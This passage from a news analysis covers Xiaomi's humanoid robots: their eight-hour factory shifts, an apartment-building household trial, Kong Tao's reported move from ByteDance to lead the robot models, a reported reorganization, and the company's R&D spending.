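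The eight-hour shift in November is more meaningful because heat, wear and small errors can build up over a day. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reports that the work met the full day's production requirements and that the robot corrected its own mistakes. Two robots covered the shift. Long Văn's *Xiaomi khoe robot hình người đã có thể làm việc* (2026) identifies them as CyberOne 02, which shares its name with the humanoid Xiaomi showed in 2022.

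Xiaomi has now answered one of the questions eWeek raised in March, how long the robots work, and partly answered another, what they do when a component is out of place. It still hasn't said how often people have to step in, which matters most because a robot that needs a person beside it saves little labor. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) raises doubts about how much of the work in the video was autonomous.

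All the tasks so far involve loading, carrying, sorting or folding. None requires a robot to fasten a part to a car, where a mistake would be harder to notice and more expensive to fix.

### Which model runs the factory robots?

In March, TechNode reported that the factory robots were based on Xiaomi-Robotics-0, with further sensing and reinforcement learning added.

It is unclear whether this was still true in November. Gasgoo names Xiaomi-Robotics-1 as the basis of the company's household trial but names no model for the factory. Xiaomi may have switched the factory to the new model too, or it may have kept improving the old one there because it already had months of experience with it. By July the robots were using fingered hands and whole-body movement, which the February model's published tests did not cover. The factory results are therefore good evidence of what Xiaomi's robotics division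 can do, but weak evidence about either open model.

### Practice in an apartment building

The household trial, in an apartment building for young employees, is a better test of the open model. According to Gasgoo, the robots carry out sequences lasting more than 30 minutes across three rooms, and the system covers over 50 tasks. The trial also produces recordings that Xiaomi can use for further training.

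Xiaomi has given no success rate, and long sequences are hard to finish. Even a robot that succeeded at each step 99% of the time would complete 20 steps without a failure only 82% of the time. But a household robot can sometimes try again, and dropping a sock does less damage than dropping a plate, so the success rate alone wouldn't show whether the robot is useful.

The apartments are still a more realistic setting than the laboratory table where the February model folded towels. But their residents work for Xiaomi and can presumably put up with a robot that is still learning.

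### A new head for the robot models

In August, Chinese media reported that Kong Tao, who had started and led the robotics team at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, was now in charge of Xiaomi's base models for robots. His ByteDance team had developed GR-2, a robot model with an average success rate of 97.7% on more than 100 tasks.

Kong had apparently been at Xiaomi for a year by then. 21st Century Business Herald, citing several people with knowledge of the matter, reported that he joined in the summer of 2025 and brought some ByteDance employees with him. If so, he arrived well before Xiaomi released its first robot model. He isn't listed as a contributor to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, but Peiyan Li, a core contributor, had previously written papers with him.

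The newspaper said the robotics division had about 200 people and was very secretive. Employees couldn't see the names of other departments, and several departments sometimes worked on the same problem.

The reported reorganization would reduce some of this duplication. IT之家, citing a WeChat account's 7 August post, reports that Xiaomi created a department for embodied intelligence and its applications under Kong. A column on Sina Tech adds that the department took over Chen Long's VLA team and Cai Rui's robot department. Chen is apparently the Long Chen who led MiMo-Embodied, Xiaomi's driving-and-robot model, and Cai is apparently the Rui Cai listed first on the February report on Xiaomi's first robot controller. Both lines of work would then be under Kong.

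The evidence for Kong's move is stronger than the evidence for the new department. The newspaper had several sources for the move, while the reports about the department seem to come from the WeChat account. TechNode's *Former ByteDance robotics head reportedly joins Xiaomi* (2026) treats even the move as unconfirmed, and neither company had commented by 12 August. The reorganization also can't explain Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which Xiaomi had finished beforehand.

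### More spending, but no price yet

Xiaomi spent 33.1 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, 37.8% more than the year before. Gasgoo reports that it plans to spend over 200 billion yuan in the next five years, and over 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) on AI in the next three. If spread evenly, that would be over 40 billion yuan a year, including over 20 billion for AI.

The AI budget covers language models and factory automation as well as robots, and Xiaomi gave no separate figure for robots. The planned total shows that the company can afford a long robotics program, but not how much it has committed to one.

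Xiaomi's November announcement included no robot for sale, no price and no launch date. Xpeng, another Chinese carmaker, aims to start selling its IRON humanoid in 2027 at a price similar to that of an electric car, according to a TechNode headline from 2 December.
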